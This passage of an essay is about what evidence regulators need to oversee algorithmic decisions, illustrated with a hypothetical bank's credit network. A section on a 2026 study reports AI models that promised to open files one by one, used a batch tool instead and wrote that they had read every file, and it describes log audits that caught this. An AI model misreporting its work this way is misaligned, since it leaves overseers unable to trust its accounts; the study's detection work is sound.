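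A financial supervisor could run much the same scheme for lenders by charging every bank a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team rerun some of the tests. A second team with the same weights and files should get the same answers, so auditing a credit network is closer to measuring smoke from a chimney than to judging whether a frontier model might deceive its developer.

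## Which evidence suits which rule

An independent auditor with full access to the bank could still collect a lot of evidence that is irrelevant to the legal question. The evidence she needs depends on what the law is meant to control, and people disagree about that. Some think the law should regulate only results. Others think a system's operator owes reasons to everyone it turns down. Still others would rather make firms plan and manage their own risks.

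### Judging a system by its results

Applicants usually value a correct decision without an explanation more than a wrong decision with a good one. Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and that evidence of its effectiveness was enough to justify prescribing it.

On this view, a rule that made the bank replace its network with a readable model could do harm. If the change raised the default rate from 6% to 7%, the bank would have 56 more defaults among the 5,600 loans it makes each year, and other borrowers would probably pay for them. Rudin replies that readable models are often just as accurate on tables of data like the bank's. The bank could check this for its own loans by building both models and comparing them.

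Rules about results also let firms find the cheapest way to comply, but they work only as well as the test that measures those results. Makers of diesel truck engines allegedly exploited this before Volkswagen did. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese describes a laboratory test that averaged the engines' emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve performance. The US government sued the manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and write that it may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

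A firm can also meet a target honestly and still cause harm that the target doesn't measure. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of medicine bottles that had to be hard for children to open. Adults struggled with them too, so many left them open. Early American air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man, but they endangered children and smaller adults. A rule that capped the gap in approval rates could fail in the same way, because the bank could close its gap by refusing 600 more applicants from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

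These cases are not a random sample, so they show how performance rules fail but not how often. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) recommends that officials examine the alternatives to performance rules just as closely, including how they would enforce them.

### A person's right to reasons

A low error rate does not help the people who are judged wrongly. If the bank's network were right about 95% of its 10,000 applicants, it would still be wrong about 500. Some of them know facts about their own cases that neither the bank nor a regulator could know. An applicant who is given "short time in current job" as the reason for the decision may realise that the bank has recorded her eight years as eight months, and she can prove it with one document. Without a reason, she would not know which document to send.

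This argument holds only if the stated reason is the real one, but a firm can often choose among several plausible reasons. Even if each of the 2,000 refusal letters to group B gave a true and lawful reason, no single letter would show that the bank approves group A more often.

A right to reasons also protects only the people who use it, so it is a good way to correct individual mistakes but a poor way to supervise a lender. If 1% of the 4,400 refused applicants challenged the decision, the bank would have 44 complaints a year, and it might find approving those 44 people cheaper than fixing the network for everyone else.

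### Making firms manage their own risks

Management rules are meant for risks for which regulators cannot write a test in advance. In 1984 an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American officials could not list every way that thousands of different plants might leak or explode, and they could not rely on counting explosions after they happened. Coglianese and Lazer describe the rule that the US workplace safety agency adopted in 1992, which requires each plant to analyse what could go wrong with its own processes, write operating procedures, and arrange an audit every three years.

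A firm could write an impressive plan and carry on as before. Coglianese and Lazer argue that what a regulator must check depends on the firm's own interests. Some firms would profit from a safer process but have never looked for one, so requiring them to look may be enough. Others know what to do but would lose money by doing it. The regulator has to check that these firms carried out their plans, and also examine the data behind the plans, because the firms have a reason to hide what they found.

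The bank has both kinds of incentive. It wants to avoid defaults, so it will test for them without any law. But if a bad loan costs €5,000 and a good one earns €400, it would rather refuse 12 reliable applicants than accept one who defaults. A regulator should therefore focus on wrongful refusals when it reads the bank's risk assessment. The regulator also needs staff who can judge the assessment. A 2002 government report that Coglianese and Lazer cite found that federal food inspectors, although present in every meat plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans.

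Some evidence suggests that these rules reduce harm. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared just over 31,000 factories in American states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals, which 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Factories under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted such programmes, and also reports strong evidence that the programmes affected releases.

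The results are encouraging because Massachusetts, for example, did not require firms to follow their plans. But factories report their own releases, so part of the improvement could come from changes in reporting. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009) quotes an earlier review that found the clearest effects where planning was mandatory, but notes that there is little evidence.

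Researchers could test these laws only because someone could weigh the chemicals. The case for management rules is strongest where results are hard to measure, but that is also where it is hardest to find out whether the rules work.

### Accountability for process and for results

Regulation works partly by making people expect to be questioned about their decisions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments and concluded that people tend to think more carefully when they expect to justify how they reached a decision than when they expect to answer only for its result.

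Later experiments suggest that the benefit of having to justify one's process depends on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Those who had to justify their process did better when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another.

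*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pools nine experiments with 1,080 participants. Overall, there was no clear difference between accountability for process and accountability for outcomes (−0.09 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03, where positive numbers favour process). Accountability for process had a large advantage on simple tasks (0.96), and accountability for outcomes had a moderate one on complex tasks (−0.48).

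These averages are uncertain because results varied far more than chance would explain, even among tasks of similar difficulty, and most of the experiments used students. The group sizes in the paper also add up to 1,362 instead of 1,080, apparently because two different experiments have identical entries.

One of the nine was unusually realistic. For ten months in 2014 and 2015, volunteers in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency predicted events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The organisers randomly assigned each person to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of their forecasting process, or on both. The combined forecasts of the accuracy group had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.33 for the process group and 0.30 for the mixed group. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was small, at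 0.23 standard deviations. But the process group's written explanations improved other people's forecasts more.

For the bank, this suggests judging a clerk who compares payslips with application forms on whether he follows the steps. The bank's developers have a complex task with uncertain results, so they should be judged mainly on how well the network performs. Their documentation will mostly help colleagues and inspectors who need to understand the network later. The experiments studied people who expected to be questioned, so they provide no evidence about the network itself.

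### When nobody can inspect the product

Some manufacturers have a problem like the bank's, because they cannot inspect a product without destroying it. To find out whether a sealed syringe is sterile, a tester has to open it. To show that syringes meet a target of no more than one contaminated in a million, she would have to open about three million and find them all sterile.

ISO 13485 is the international standard on quality management for medical devices. Clause 7.5.6 requires manufacturers to *validate* any process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" by later monitoring or measurement (BONEZONE, *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, 2022). This means showing in advance that the process consistently produces what it should.

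For the syringes, engineers can put a million heat-resistant spores in the coldest part of the steriliser. If their tests show that each minute of heat kills 90% of the spores still alive, the expected number of survivors after 12 minutes is

1,000,000 × 0.1¹² = 0.000001

or one in a million. For later batches, the manufacturer mainly has to check that the time and temperature stayed within the limits.

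American law now incorporates this principle. The Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote the agency's quality rules around ISO 13485, effective February 2026. Section 820.10(a) of the current text, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), requires manufacturers to document a quality system that complies with the standard. A device is legally "adulterated" if its maker breaks the rule.

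The earlier rule worked similarly. An FDA guide instructed inspectors to find out first whether later inspection and testing could fully verify the result. Even when testing could do this, manufacturers still needed a sound process. BONEZONE quotes a 1996 official statement that they should not rely solely on inspection and testing.

Wrongful refusals are defects that the bank cannot see, so the principle supports requiring evidence of how the bank built and tested its network. The words "is not verified" also cover the refusals that the bank could check by making trial loans to some rejected applicants, because most banks would choose not to make those loans.

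The comparison fails because the bank can't make the same kind of calculation. Engineers can predict one survivor in a million because heat kills spores at a known and steady rate. Nobody knows a similar law that connects a training procedure to a network's errors on people the bank has never lent to. The bank could convincingly validate the software that copies figures from application forms, but not the network's predictions about those people.

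### Skipped procedures and missing error rates

Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about process evidence. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a job. Six models were told to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool that could handle the files in a batch. Shin compared what the models wrote with a log of the tools they used. In at least 90% of the 60 sessions with the default wording, the models said they would open the files individually, but they did so in none of the 60. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times, then used the batch tool every time.

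A test of the results might miss this, because a batch summary can be correct. The model's own account may not help either. If a model writes "I read every file" whether or not it did, readers can't tell from that sentence which is true. When nine people saw only the models' text, their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate.

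The headline result exaggerates the problem. Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files". When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models had compliance rates between 90% and 100%. A single correction also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where it was tested. The models are now old, and one author ran the whole study.

The differences between tasks are more informative. The models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but followed the instruction to find and mask personal data before analysing a file only 4% of the time, although this task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin explains the gap by arguing that training rewards text that looks helpful, and that written reasons look helpful while masking does not. But the paper also lists audit trails among the procedures that models skip most often, which contradicts its figures.

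*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that lawyers already have too much process and too little measurement. Williams, who works for the New York courts, studied the state's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. Under these documents, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, check its output in proportion to the task, and review what they file. To do this sensibly, a lawyer would need to know how often each tool fails at each task, but almost nobody has measured this. The documents instead recommend written policies, training, small private trials and human review.

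These substitutes can fail badly. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm's written policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing fabrications. Human review is particularly weak against omissions. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but she has to redo the research to find out that the tool missed an important case.

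Shin and Williams use "process" to mean different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Williams objects to policies and training courses that take the place of measurement. Shin's logs record what a model did in each session, and counting the skipped steps gives an error rate, the kind of evidence Williams wants. Shin's results also support Williams's complaint, because a model's statement that it would follow a procedure was poor evidence that it did.

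They would still disagree about a procedure that people follow but nobody has shown to work. Shin cites a study of 7,688 patients at eight hospitals that introduced a surgical safety checklist. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. But David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists, and found no significant fall in complications or deaths. An inspector who counted only completed checklists could have called both programmes a success.

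Williams therefore has the better argument when a procedure is only a means to a result, as human review is. A regulator should find out how many errors the review catches before relying on it. When the law requires a procedure for its own sake, such as masking personal data before anyone analyses it, Shin's audit of the logs is the right evidence even if every result is correct.

### Conditions that favour each kind of evidence

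A regulator can rely on results only if enough of the harm comes to light in time to act. Suppose a system makes λ decisions a year and a share p of them cause harm. The harm takes d years to appear, and people notice a share q of it and trace it to the system. After t years, where t is greater than d, the regulator can expect to have seen about

N = λ p q (t − d)

harmful decisions. The bank makes 5,600 loans a year. If 6% of them default, defaults take 18 months to appear, and the bank records them all, N after two years is 5,600 × 0.06 × 1 × 0.5, or 168. That is enough to judge how well the network predicts default. If a harm affected one in a million of the bank's 10,000 decisions a year and took equally long to appear, N would be 0.005. For wrongful refusals q is zero, so waiting longer would not help.

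When N is very small, as it is for explosions at chemical plants, the regulator needs evidence about design, tests and safeguards instead.

A harm can also be common and visible without clearly being the firm's fault. The US Department of Agriculture backed up its rules on food safety plans with limits on bacteria in meat. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2001), an appeals court rejected the Salmonella limits, partly because the tests also counted bacteria already in the meat when it reached the plant. The bank could similarly argue that its approval gap comes from differences in applicants' debts. A regulator can test this by comparing approval rates among applicants with similar debts.

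The department had good reasons to use both kinds of rule. The limits could not replace the plans, because the department could test only a limited number of samples and some meat had to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrived. But the limits let inspectors check whether the plans worked.

Williams describes software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit, a legal use of AI for which good error rates exist. The software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, lawyers can determine the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and courts accept a rate as the standard. The bank's network also sorts cases into two groups, but the bank can determine the right answer only for people who got a loan, and whether a rate is the right standard depends on the law.

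Outcome rates are the natural evidence when the law forbids a result, such as an unjustified gap between groups. They are not enough when the law forbids basing a decision on something, such as an applicant's religion. Showing that kind of violation requires evidence about the particular decision, such as a counterfactual test or messages between staff.

The evidence needed also depends on the remedy. A regulator that wants to fine the bank or make it change the network can use totals, but an applicant who wants a refusal reversed needs evidence from her own file while she still wants the loan.

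Some checks also take much more work than others. Rerunning the bank's network with another postcode takes almost no time, so a bank has little excuse for not doing it. If a loan officer took an hour to re-examine each refusal, a year's refusals would take 4,400 hours. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors can confirm with an occasional visit that a plant has installed refrigeration, but may need to be there almost constantly to know that staff keep surfaces clean. Likewise, an occasional visit would show whether the bank has a system that lets loan officers override the network, but a regulator would need continuous records or unannounced checks to know whether the officers read files before confirming refusals.

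### Five questions about the bank

The table applies these conditions to five legal questions about the bank's network.

| Legal question | Evidence that helps answer it | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Was this refusal lawful? | The log of the applicant's five inputs, compared with her documents, and reruns that change the input in the stated reason and the inputs it leaves out | Whether she would have repaid |
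| Is a group disadvantaged? | Approval rates for each group, with a confidence interval and the number of applicants whose group is unknown | Why the rates differ, and how many reliable applicants the network refused in each group |
| Was a forbidden factor used? | The list of inputs, reruns with different postcodes, and staff messages about why the bank chose each input | Whether postcode matters because it reveals group membership or because it reveals something lawful, such as local unemployment |
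| Was the system competently built? | The development file with all test reports, interviews with staff, and an outsider's repeat of some tests | Whether the bank left out tests that the network failed, and how it performs on people who never got a loan |
| Is it still the same system? | A commitment to the tested weights, and reruns of past decisions that an auditor picks at random | Whether the bank kept some decisions out of the log, and whether today's applicants still resemble those in the test data |
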